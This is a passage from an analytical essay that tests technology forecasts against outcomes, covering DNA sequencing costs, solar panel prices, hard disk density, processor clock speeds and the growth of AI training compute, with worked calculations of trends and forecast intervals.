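A least-squares line through these four points doubles every 2.8 years and reaches 11 million bases in 2012. Carlson's figure for 2012 is 54 billion, almost 5,000 times as many. Four points leave only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 460 either way. Carlson's figure is still ten times the upper end of that interval.

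Carlson did not make this forecast himself. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (Carlson, 2005), he wrote that his plots were not meant as "a quantitative prediction of the future", though he guessed that they gave a lower bound on future productivity. He argued that biology should change much faster than chipmaking because biology was cheap, whereas the pace of chipmaking depended on planning and financing factories that cost billions of dollars. He was right about the direction, and he based his argument on the economics of the two industries rather than on the four points. In *"Learning Curves" and Genomics*, Carlson (2008) called another extrapolation "a weak prediction" because any departure from the current average doubling rate would make it wrong.

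### How many human genomes by 2025?

Cheaper sequencing produced much more data, and people began to forecast its volume as well. In *Big Data*, Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015) asked how much computing and storage genomics would need by 2025. They estimated that sequence data had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade. They also considered two slower rates: doubling every 12 months, which was Illumina's own estimate, and every 18 months, which they equated with Moore's law.

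They put the world's sequencing capacity in 2015 at more than 35 petabases a year (a petabase is a million billion bases) and counted about 250,000 human genomes that laboratories had sequenced or were sequencing. Many of these were exomes, which cover only the one or two percent of the genome that codes for proteins. Ten years of growth from those starting points would give:

| Doubling time | Yearly capacity in 2025, petabases | Human genomes by 2025 |
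|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 million | 36 billion |
| 12 months | 36,000 | 256 million |
| 18 months | 3,600 | 25 million |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 1,400. The seven-month rate would produce more than four genomes for every person alive. Cancer researchers do sequence people more than once, but the number of human genomes still could not have grown at the historical rate for ten years without a very different kind of demand.

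Stephens and colleagues used population rather than that rate to forecast between 100 million and 2 billion sequenced human genomes by 2025. They suggested that as many as a quarter of the people in developed countries, and half that share elsewhere, might have their genomes sequenced, which would resemble the distribution of internet users. With roughly 1.3 billion of the world's 8 billion people in developed countries, these shares come to about 1.2 billion genomes. They don't explain how they arrived at the two ends of the range. They describe the growth as four to five orders of magnitude, but going from 250,000 to 100 million is a factor of 400, or doubling about every 14 months, and going to 2 billion is a factor of 8,000, or doubling about every 9 months.

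There were already signs in 2015 that growth had slowed. *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, a report on the main public archives, stated that their raw data was doubling every 20.6 months in October 2015 and that this doubling time was getting longer. The total output of the NHGRI centres doubled every five months between October 2007 and October 2011, but only every 19 months from then until July 2015. Neither source covers the whole world, and Stephens and colleagues point out that most sequence data had not reached the archives. Still, both suggest that the seven-month average combined a few years of very fast growth after the new machines arrived with a slower period that had already begun.

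A worldwide count for 2025 is hard to establish because hospitals and companies don't publish every genome they sequence, but the total was very probably below 100 million, the bottom of the forecast range. UK Biobank, a British health study and one of the largest sequencing projects, released the whole genomes of about 490,000 people in 2023, and it would take about 200 projects of that size to reach 100 million. By May 2022, the NHGRI centres had sequenced about 20 petabases since the programme began, enough for about 220,000 human genomes at thirtyfold coverage.

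Costs support the same conclusion. Stephens and colleagues wrote that sequencing hundreds of millions of people would require the price to fall from about $1,000 by at least another one or two orders of magnitude, to $100 or less. NHGRI's figure for 2022 was still $525. Even at $200 per genome, the figure for a fully used NovaSeq X, sequencing 100 million genomes would cost $20 billion, excluding interpretation.

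Discover's *243 full human genomes sequenced per second* quotes an earlier, bolder forecast that by 2020 it might be mathematically feasible to sequence all of humanity within twelve months. The Discover writer warned against ten-year exponential projections and guessed instead that at least hundreds of thousands of people, if not millions, would have been sequenced by then. The count had reached the lower figure by 2015, at about 250,000, if exomes and work in progress are included.

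### What the early costs could not show about a new method

The six costs up to 2006 reflect only how quickly laboratories were improving Sanger sequencing, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a change of method was or how large its effect would be.

The random walk's interval would have needed a volatility of about 0.36, instead of the measured 0.20, to include the 2015 cost. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly tend to be more volatile, which gave some reason to distrust such a low figure for sequencing, though that reason comes from other technologies.

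The volatility is much higher with the break included. Farmer and Lafond's costs for 2001 to 2013 have a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. If the 2006 forecaster had known that volatility, the 95% interval for October 2015 would have extended a factor of about 3,500 above and below the central forecast, from $56 to $690,000,000. That interval contains the actual cost but is far too wide for planning a research budget.

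Waiting until 2013 to make the forecast would not have helped much. Extending the average rate of decline over those 13 years gives about $4.50 for May 2022, less than a hundredth of the actual cost. The interval runs from less than half a cent to about $5,000, roughly the 2013 cost, so even after 13 years of data and an almost 19,000-fold fall, it barely excludes the possibility that the decline was over.

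Even the volatility of 0.83 is a doubtful summary, because about two-thirds of the variance comes from the change between October 2007 and October 2008. The formula treats every year's change as a draw from the same bell curve, but most of the recorded changes were moderate and a few were very large. An interval wide enough to cover a change of method is therefore much too wide for ordinary years, while a narrower interval that fits those years does not cover such a change.

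Information from outside the series could have helped more. In 2006 a forecaster could have learned that the new machines were available and read far more DNA at once. That would have justified expecting costs to fall faster than the line, as Carlson did. It would not have been enough to predict the size of the fall, which also depended on how much coverage the shorter fragments needed and how soon the centres could use the machines for routine work.

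## Solar panels: price forecasts from the 1970s to 2025

Manufacturers price solar panels per watt of peak capacity, the power a panel delivers in full sunlight. Forecasters have tried to predict that price since the early 1970s, when solar cells were mainly a power supply for satellites. A trend fitted to the first six yearly prices, from 1975 to 1980, gives a forecast for 1992 that is one-sixth of the actual price. The forecast from early DNA sequencing costs, in contrast, was far too high.

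The usual price series covers the panel, or module, but not its installation. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) builds the series from three sources, switching between them in 2004 and 2010. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists the yearly prices in 2021 dollars, along with the world's cumulative solar capacity. The price fell from $115 per watt in 1975 to $0.26 in 2022. Prices below are also in 2021 dollars unless another year is given.

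### The goal of 50 cents a watt

In October 1973, researchers met in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, to plan the development of solar cells for use on the ground. Joseph Lindmayer, who had just founded the solar company Solarex, told them that a finished panel could be produced for $20 per watt. A year later, a US government task force proposed a programme to cut the price to $0.50 per watt by 1985. Paul Maycock, who later ran the government's solar cell programme, recalls in a retrospective talk in *The Jet Propulsion Laboratory Low-Cost Solar Array Project 1974-1986* that the goals came from a complicated consensus among experts in government and industry. They were therefore targets rather than a fitted trend.

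A government plan of 1978 set the goals in 1975 dollars, which are worth about four 2021 dollars each:

| Goal, 1975 dollars | Goal, 2021 dollars | Actual price in that year | Year the price reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 in 1982 | $8 | $22.90 | 1995 |
| $0.50 in 1986 | $2 | $12.40 | 2011 |
| $0.10 to $0.30 in 1990 | $0.40 to $1.20 | $10.50 | 2012 (upper end) |

The 1986 price was six times the goal, which the industry took another 25 years to reach. Output fell even further short, since the plan's target was 500 megawatts a year by 1986 and the world installed about 23 that year.

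The plan's dates were explicitly conditional on funding. Congress called for nearly $2 billion in 1978, but the Reagan administration cut the budget and moved it towards high-risk research. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory then had to cancel five contracts meant to prepare for commercial production. Maycock blames these cuts for the delay, though he admits that the first targets were "a bit optimistic". Standard Solar's *What I got right and wrong 43 years ago before Congress* gives a similar account from a witness who had expected solar power to be competitive by 1986 and was "off by about 30 years". Nobody can say how much sooner a fully funded programme would have reached its targets.

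Other planners used the goals as if they were forecasts. A study of solar power stations in space, *Technical, Environmental, Economic Evaluation of SPS V1 Summary*, cited the goals, called a range of $0.10 to $0.50 per watt reasonable, and used that range in its calculations.

The price per watt also doesn't reflect how much longer modules came to last. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (1986), a typical module from 1975 lasted less than a year, while engineers expected one from 1986 to last more than ten. Over those years the price per watt fell by a factor of nine, and the price per watt per year of use by a factor of roughly ninety.

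### Wright's law and a forecast for 1985

Some forecasters of the 1970s based their predictions on production instead of time. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had described the relationship for aircraft in 1936. Wright's law states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles:

p = a · x^(−b),

where p is the cost, x is cumulative production, and a and b are constants. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.80, a fall of 20%. A curve of this kind is called a learning curve or an experience curve, and it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

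A trend in time implies that cost falls as the years pass, however much the industry makes. Under Wright's law, cost stops falling if production stops. But the two are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), the cost is proportional to e^(−bgt), and the drift is

μ = −b · g.

From 1975 to 1980, cumulative solar capacity grew at a rate g of 0.54, and b was 0.48. Their product is 0.26, the size of the yearly drift in price. We can tell which law fits better only if the growth of production changes. Even then, the direction of cause is uncertain, because lower prices also increase sales.

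In *Czochralski-Silicon Solar Cell Arrays* (1980), written for the US government's Solar Energy Research Institute, Robert Moore used Wright's law to forecast the price of solar panels in 1985. He split the cost of a panel into the silicon wafer, the processing that turns it into a cell, and the final assembly. Each part had its own production history. Chipmakers had been buying wafers for years, so cumulative wafer production only doubled between 1974 and 1979, while production of panels for use on the ground grew 80-fold.

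For assembly, Robert Moore's middle case assumed a 25% fall in cost with each doubling. Eighty-fold growth is 6.3 doublings, so a cost of $1,160 per square metre in 1974 becomes 1,160 × 0.75^6.3, or $188, in 1979. Adding the three parts gave $10.60 per watt in 1979 dollars, compared with the industry's standard price of $10. Moore counted this as a successful test, but he already knew the 1979 price, and his estimates ranged from $8.90 to $12.60 as he tried falls of 20%, 25% and 30%.

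His central forecast for 1985 was about $3.20 in 1979 dollars. He gave 10% confidence to a price of $2.20 and 90% to one of $4.80, and called these levels highly subjective. The actual price was about $4.90 in 1979 dollars, slightly above his range. Some of that gap may come from the choice of price series, since the later series also gives a higher price for 1979, about $12.30.

The forecast came that close partly by luck. Robert Moore assumed that manufacturers would produce 240 megawatts in 1985, as the government hoped, but the world installed only about 20. He also seems to have made a mistake, because his production figures imply 19,000-fold growth in panels for use on the ground between 1974 and 1985, while his cost table uses 952-fold growth. The figures for cell processing differ in the same direction. With his production figures, the central forecast would have been about $2.20,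 less than half the actual price.

### How the fitted rate depends on the years

The rate of improvement changed greatly from one period to another, whichever law one uses. These rates come from the first and last year of each period in Gapminder's table:

| Period | Growth in cumulative capacity | Price fall per year | Price fall per doubling of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | 15-fold | 23% | 28% |
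| 1980–1990 | 27-fold | 10% | 21% |
| 1990–2000 | 5-fold | 6% | 23% |
| 2000–2008 | 13-fold | 4% | 8% |
| 2008–2013 | 9-fold | 29% | 42% |
| 2013–2022 | 8-fold | 11% | 30% |
| 1975–2022 | 1.9 million-fold | 12% | 25% |

Wright's law did well until 2000. The yearly fall in price slowed from 23% to 6%, but production growth slowed too, so the fall per doubling stayed between 21% and 28%. Extending the yearly trend of 1975–1980 gives a price of $2.44 for 1990. Applying the 1975–1980 rate per doubling to the world's actual capacity in 1990 gives $6.60. The actual price was $10.50, so Wright's law was off by a factor of 1.6 and the time trend by a factor of 4.3.

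But a forecaster in 1980 did not know the capacity of 1990. If they had extrapolated it from the early growth in capacity, Wright's law would have given the same $2.44. This dependence on a second forecast helps explain why the two laws have been about equally accurate across many technologies.

Both laws failed in the 2000s. The price was $4.11 in 2004 and $4.15 in 2008, although capacity grew almost fivefold. The usual explanation is a shortage of purified silicon, as subsidies in Germany and Spain raised demand faster than suppliers could build new plants. Prices stayed well above production costs until supply caught up. Robert Moore had already identified purified silicon as the "core" cost to reduce, but extrapolating past prices could not show when it would run short.

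Someone fitting Wright's law in 2008 would have found that prices fell 8% with each doubling of capacity using data starting in 2000, or 20% using data starting in 1975. Even with the correct capacity for 2020, these rates give prices for that year of $2.62 and $1.17, while the actual price was $0.32. Using the longer record more than halved the forecast, but it was still almost four times the actual price.

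A change in the data exaggerates the steep fall after 2008. From 2010, Our World in Data uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. Until late 2013, these prices are for thin-film modules, a different type of panel. With Farmer and Lafond's own price for 2013, the fall from 2008 to 2013 is 37% per doubling instead of 42%.

### A forecast from 2013, checked in 2025

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast with explicit error bars, so it can be checked. Their data ended in 2013 at $0.82 per watt in 2013 dollars. They used 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15, and the extended formula that allows for correlated shocks. They set the correlation parameter, θ, to 0.63, the value that best matched their test forecasts for other technologies.

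For 2025 the lead time is 12 years. The median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or $0.25. The variance of the forecast's logarithm is K² · A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m).

With m = 33 and τ = 12, A* is 41.6 and the standard deviation is 0.82. Farmer and Lafond's 95% interval extends two standard deviations in each direction, a factor of 5.1 in price, and runs from $0.05 to $1.27.

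The average module price in 2025 was $0.09 per watt, according to an industry survey reported in TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. US prices overall rose about 36% between 2013 and 2025, so this is about $0.066 in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was 3.7 times the actual price. The natural logarithm of 3.7 is 1.31, and dividing that by the forecast's standard deviation of 0.82 puts the outcome 1.6 standard deviations below the median. Under the formula, a price that low or lower had about a 5% chance.

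The outcome is therefore inside the interval, but this is weak support because the interval spans a factor of 26. The outcome is inside only because the forecast allows for correlated shocks. Without that allowance, the standard deviation would be 0.61 and the outcome would be 2.2 standard deviations away, outside the 95% interval. Solar prices alone gave little reason to assume a correlation of 0.63, since the estimate from them was 0.05. The higher value came from evidence on other technologies.

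The size of the miss also depends on the price used. If the forecast started from the European benchmark for 2013, about $0.63 in 2013 dollars, the median for 2025 would be $0.19 and the miss would be 1.3 standard deviations. Prices also differ between countries. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports $0.11 in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States. The American price is about $0.21 in 2013 dollars, almost equal to the median forecast of $0.22 for 2026. But tariffs raise American prices, so a global average is the fairer test.

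That average may be temporarily low. According to TaiyangNews, manufacturers can make more than 1,260 gigawatts of cells a year but shipped 706 gigawatts of modules, and a glut of that size pushes prices towards or below cost. Module prices rose 9% in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), finds that the cost of solar power has begun to stabilise, and the agency expects it to fall more slowly up to 2035.

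Farmer and Lafond also gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. That outcome is now almost ruled out, because the price would have to rise more than twelvefold within five years.

### The same method with six prices

The extended formula also gives rough intervals for forecasts from only six prices, with the same lead time of 12 years. The last row of this table uses 34 prices for comparison:

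| Prices used | Drift | Volatility | Forecast | 95% interval | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | −0.26 | 0.08 | $1.46 in 1992 | $0.22 to $9.85 | $9.09 |
| 2003–2008 | −0.03 | 0.09 | $3.00 in 2020 | $0.35 to $25 | $0.32 |
| 2008–2013 | −0.35 | 0.17 | $0.011 in 2025 | $0.0002 to $0.58 | $0.077 |
| 1975–2008 | −0.10 | 0.10 | $1.24 in 2020 | $0.41 to $3.77 | $0.32 |

The three forecasts from six prices were wrong by factors of 6, 10 and 7, and not all in the same direction. The forecast from 34 prices was wrong by a factor of 4, about the same error as Farmer and Lafond's 2013 forecast. A longer record roughly halved the error, but we can't tell from four overlapping cases of one technology how much it usually helps.

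The width of the intervals was not a reliable guide to these errors. The interval based on 1975–1980 extends a factor of 6.8 above and below the forecast, not much more than the 5.1 of the 2013 forecast, although it uses five annual price changes instead of 33. The early price had fallen very regularly, so the measured volatility was only 0.08. With the 0.15 that Farmer and Lafond later measured, the factor would have been 32. The actual interval barely contained the 1992 price, and without the allowance for correlated shocks its upper end would have been $6.30.

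Both intervals that start in 2008 missed the 2020 price, including the one based on 34 prices. In 2008 the silicon shortage was still keeping the price high, and the random walk treated this temporary shock as permanent. A forecaster who knew about the shortage would have had reason to expect a lower price than the formula gave, just as one who knew about the new machines in 2006 would have had reason to expect lower sequencing costs.

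### Forecasts by experts

Governments often ask specialists for forecasts instead of fitting a curve. In an expert elicitation, researchers interview or survey specialists and ask for a range of future costs with probabilities. Their estimates can take account of factors such as a silicon shortage, which past prices alone do not show.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether expert surveys or models forecast costs better in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies with both survey and cost data, made forecasts from various past years and compared them with 2019 costs. They used four models, each based on either time or cumulative capacity (CMCC, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*).

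The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, as the 2013 forecast for solar did. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though their past ranges had missed more often.

Six technologies are a small sample, and their costs are not fully independent, because policies that favour clean energy can lower several at once. Experts have also sometimes been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They recommend using trends and expert judgement together.

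Expert forecasts and trend extrapolations sometimes agreed. Farmer and Lafond found their solar forecast broadly similar to expert answers in a 2008 survey on how likely the price was to fall below $0.30 per watt by 2030. Their formula puts that chance at about 75%. The European benchmark price, in 2013 dollars, fell below that level in 2020.

### The dispute over the International Energy Agency's scenarios

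Forecasts of how much solar capacity the world would build caused a sharper argument. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios of future energy supply. Critics such as the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra have compared successive editions with what was actually built. For years, the agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying near their level at the time of publication, while actual installations kept rising.

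The International Energy Agency's 2014 "high renewables" scenario was ambitious, but its figures for yearly solar installations were still too low. In the scenario, solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version, and yearly installations peaked at about 200 gigawatts between 2025 and 2040. The world added more than 500 gigawatts in 2025 alone, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026).

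The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Each one shows what would follow from stated assumptions, and the main scenarios assume the policies that governments have adopted or announced. If governments later adopt stronger policies, a projection that turns out too low does not by itself show that the agency's model was wrong. This defence is reasonable for a single scenario but less convincing for a long series that were all too low, especially when the assumed costs of panels were also too high. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) finds that most energy models have underestimated the growth of renewables and overestimated their costs. A fair test would rerun the old models with the policies that governments actually adopted, to separate errors about policy from errors about technology.

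Extrapolating the growth of solar energy did not work well either. Farmer and Lafond noted that it had grown 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use grew 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a rough comparison without error bars, and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. At 42.5% a year, solar would have grown 24-fold between 2013 and 2022, but capacity grew less than eightfold, or about 25% a year. Some forecasters try to anticipate such slowdowns by fitting S-curves.

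## Hard disks, processor speeds and AI training compute: steady trends that slowed

Growth in solar capacity slowed gradually as the industry got bigger, while growth in hard disk density, processor clock speed and the computing power used to train AI models slowed more abruptly. In all three of these cases, engineers or analysts had named the likely obstacle beforehand. Some of them still forecast rapid growth because they did not know when the obstacle would start to slow it.

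### Hard disks and the forecast for 2020

A hard disk stores each bit in a small patch of magnetic grains on a spinning platter. Packing more bits into each square inch makes storage cheaper, since a denser platter costs little more to produce.

The growth rate of this density had changed several times before anyone called it a law. According to StorageNewsletter, density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 780,000 in 1971, or about 50% a year. It then rose by about 25% a year for two decades. Growth later sped up. In 2005 Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the trend after Mark Kryder, an engineer and former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* quotes the law as a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months.

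Disk density doubled every 13 months only in its fastest years. The Register (2014) repeats the magazine's figure of a 50-million-fold increase since the first disk drive, which works out to a doubling every 23 months from 1956 to 2005. Extending the 13-month rate from 2005 would have given roughly 1,900 terabits per square inch in 2020, when disks held about one.

Kryder's own forecast was more cautious. In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and Kim asked whether any new kind of memory could replace disks by 2020 and, for comparison, projected what disks would offer by then. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, they projected that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold over 14 terabytes and cost about $40. A typical drive at the time held 500 gigabytes and cost about $100, so the forecast implied that capacity would grow 35% a year and that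 the price per gigabyte would fall 32% a year, from 20 cents to 0.3 cents. The Register gives the forecast capacity as more than 40 terabytes, which would make the error about three times larger.

In 2020, 2.5-inch drives with two platters held up to 2 terabytes and sold for roughly $70. That was a seventh of the forecast capacity at about 12 times the forecast price per gigabyte. The actual price per gigabyte had fallen by about 15% a year.

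The slowdown was hard to recognise at first because, soon after it began, floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in October 2011 and prices jumped. *Patting Myself on Back* (2017), a blog post about a 2014 review of disk prices by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, points out that the slowdown had started in 2010, before the floods. By 2014 a byte cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied. *Storage Media Update* (2020) described the price curve as a rapid fall, a flat stretch after the floods and then a much slower fall. Forecasters could mistake this lasting change for a temporary effect of the floods, whereas the silicon shortage of the 2000s had made a temporary rise in solar prices look permanent.

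The lasting cause was that fitting more bits on a platter requires smaller magnetic grains, and very small grains lose their magnetisation at room temperature. More stable materials need a stronger magnetic field than a tiny recording head can produce. One solution, heat-assisted recording, uses a laser to briefly warm the spot being written, but it took much longer to reach the market than planned. Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth* reports that the older method, perpendicular recording, had been "running out of steam for quite a while". Manufacturers added capacity by raising the number of platters in their largest drives from seven to nine.

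Adding platters is a more expensive way to grow. Decad (2013), in slides from IBM, writes the industry's output as

bytes shipped = storage density × area of recording surface manufactured.

Fast density growth lets a company ship more bytes without building much new manufacturing capacity, but when growth is slow, more bytes require more disk surface, which is expensive, and the industry's revenue was flat. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn's *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* puts disk density growth at only 14% a year from 2008 to 2016. In 2023, IBM's *Future of Archival Storage* described disk scaling as stagnant. A more recent industry roadmap projects some recovery, with 60-terabyte drives in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap*.

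Engineers knew about the physical problem well before 2009. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in* cites a paper from 2000 on whether magnetic recording at one terabit per square inch was feasible. Disks were stuck at about that density twenty years later.

But the same forecast shows that a known limit is not enough to predict a slowdown. Kryder and Kim also expected flash memory, the storage used in phones, to reach technical limits before 2020 that would stop it from replacing disks. Fontana and colleagues found flash density still growing 33% a year in 2016, with no sign of slowing. Flash makers had found a way around their limit by stacking memory cells in layers instead of only shrinking them, while disk makers did not get around their own known limit in time. Flash went on to replace disks in most laptops.

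### Processor speeds and the ten-gigahertz chip

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps its circuits can take per second, and one gigahertz is a billion steps per second. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 1.5 gigahertz in 2000, so the speed doubled about every 22 months.

Around 2000, many people expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz within a few years. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* extrapolated from a single earlier example. Intel's previous family of chips had become almost nine times faster during its life, so the article argued that the new Pentium 4 family should reach 8 to 10 gigahertz in five years. Intel's own forecasts used much longer records. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, used thirty years of Intel processors to predict 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010.

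The chip industry also published and regularly revised a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its figures were partly requirements for suppliers and partly predictions, and Kahng acknowledged this tension in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002). The processor speeds from the 1999 edition come from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, those from the 2001 edition from Kahng, and those from the later edition from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007).

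| Forecast | Target year | Forecast, gigahertz | Intel's fastest desktop chip, gigahertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Intel, 1996 | 2006 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Industry roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 | 3.8 |
| AnandTech, about 2000 | 2005 | 8 to 10 | 3.8 |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 | Under 4 |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 | Under 4 |
| Industry roadmap, 2007 | 2022 | 14.3 | 5.8, in short bursts |

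Some specialised chips ran faster, and IBM sold a 5.2-gigahertz mainframe processor in 2010, but none came near 10.

The two oldest forecasts come from Intel engineers, and both appear in *The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996). The 1989 forecast was six times too low, although it was based on twenty years of data. Gelsinger, who had helped make it, cited that underestimate when introducing the 2001 forecast, which was at least five times too high. Yu's forecast of 4 gigahertz for 2006 was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out, as speeds rose faster than Yu expected until 2004 and then stopped rising.

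In late 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* reported that the top model would run at 3.8 gigahertz and that Intel would put more effort into chips with two cores. Sooman, in *Intel drops plans for 4GHz Pentium 4*, recalled that the design was originally supposed to reach 10 gigahertz.

### Why chips could no longer shed the heat

Most of the power a chip used at that time went into switching its transistors. That power is roughly proportional to

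N · C · V² · f,

where N is the number of transistors, C the electrical capacitance of each one, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips shrank the transistors to about 0.7 times their previous length. Capacitance fell to 0.7 and, ideally, voltage did too, while speed rose by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor then changed by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, which is about one half. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the chip got faster without getting hotter.

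By 2001 this no longer worked. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage makes the leakage harder to control. In Kahng's slides, voltage falls only to 0.85 of its previous value each generation. Designers had also been doubling the clock speed each generation, and they got half of that improvement by doing less work in each step. Power per transistor is therefore multiplied by 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1.0, so doubling the number of transistors on a chip of the same size doubles its heat. Kahng concluded that speed could not keep doubling each generation, partly because the steps were already close to the shortest practical length.

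Intel and the roadmap's designers knew that power consumption was a problem. Yu called for "breakthrough thinking" on power in 1996. Gelsinger warned that extending existing trends would lead to "prohibitively large" power consumption and that "business as usual" would not work, but still predicted 20 to 30 gigahertz in the same talk. That was below the trend, since another decade like the 1990s would have led to 68 gigahertz. The 2001 roadmap's forecast also slowed, to a doubling every three years, but the right forecast was almost no growth.

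In an engineering talk, Naffziger (2006) estimated that power would realistically limit clock speeds to about 4 gigahertz. The 2007 roadmap cut the expected growth in speed from 17% to 8% a year to keep chips below 200 watts, which was still too high. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011) stated that power controlled how far chips could scale and that clock speeds had flattened in several markets.

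Transistor counts kept growing, as Moore had forecast. Gelsinger also correctly predicted a billion transistors per processor for 2010. He made this forecast and the speed forecast at the same company and from the same thirty-year history, so the length of the record couldn't show which one would hold.

### AI training compute: doubling every 3.4 months

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, which researchers call compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold.

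The full analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, included about 15 training runs. They had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for their time and come with enough information to estimate that compute. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three. It argued that the trend could continue for "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon, but gave no forecast for a particular year.

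The first and last runs in the title almost determine the result. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from autumn 2012, used about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing model from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much, or about 1,700. That is 18.2 doublings in 60 months, or one every 3.3 months.

Extending the 3.4-month doubling time forward from AlphaGo Zero gives the following values. OpenAI estimated the actual compute for GPT-3, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated it for the other two models.

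| Model | Date | 2018 line, petaflop/s-days | Estimated use | Line divided by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 940,000 | 3,640 | 260 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 970 million | 240,000 | 4,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 290 billion | 6 million | 50,000 |

The trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a difference within the error of the estimates. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, found less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten on OpenAI's trend line. Compute then began growing again, but more slowly, doubling roughly every six months from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

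Epoch AI keeps a much larger database of models. In 2022 it used more than 100 of them to estimate that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. A 2024 update, using several hundred models, found that compute had grown four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months. A line from AlexNet to Grok 4 gives a similar doubling time of 5.1 months. Leading developers now disclose little about their training runs, so estimates for models from 2026 are less certain.

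### How record-setters steepen a slope

Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months produces a 40-billion-fold increase, compared with a million-fold increase for doubling every six months. Much of the gap between these doubling times comes from OpenAI's series ending with AlphaGo Zero. On the line from AlexNet to Grok 4, a typical record run in October 2017 would have used about 20 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used nearly 90 times that. The natural logarithm of 90 is 4.5, and spreading that over five years adds 0.9 to the annual drift between the first and last runs. That raises the drift from 1.6 to 2.5 and shortens the doubling time from about five months to a little over three.

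The estimated growth rate depends heavily on whether one counts large or small training runs. OpenAI separately listed the June 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models, as an example of important work with modest compute. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. If this model replaces AlphaGo Zero as the endpoint, the line from AlexNet doubles only every 14 months. That comparison understates growth because it uses a small run to represent 2017.

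A trend fitted to record-setting training runs can also be steeper than the trend in typical runs when nobody picks an extreme endpoint. Suppose the sizes of training runs in any one year are lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The largest of 10 runs is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the typical run, and the largest of 100 is 2.51 above it. If the number of runs per year grows from 10 to 100 over five years, the record rises about ninefold even if the typical run doesn't grow. If the typical run instead doubles every six months, the record doubles every 4.5 months.

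OpenAI looked at the largest runs because it wanted to know how powerful the best models could become. But a growing number of attempts, or one extraordinary run, won't necessarily keep raising the compute used in the largest runs at the same rate.

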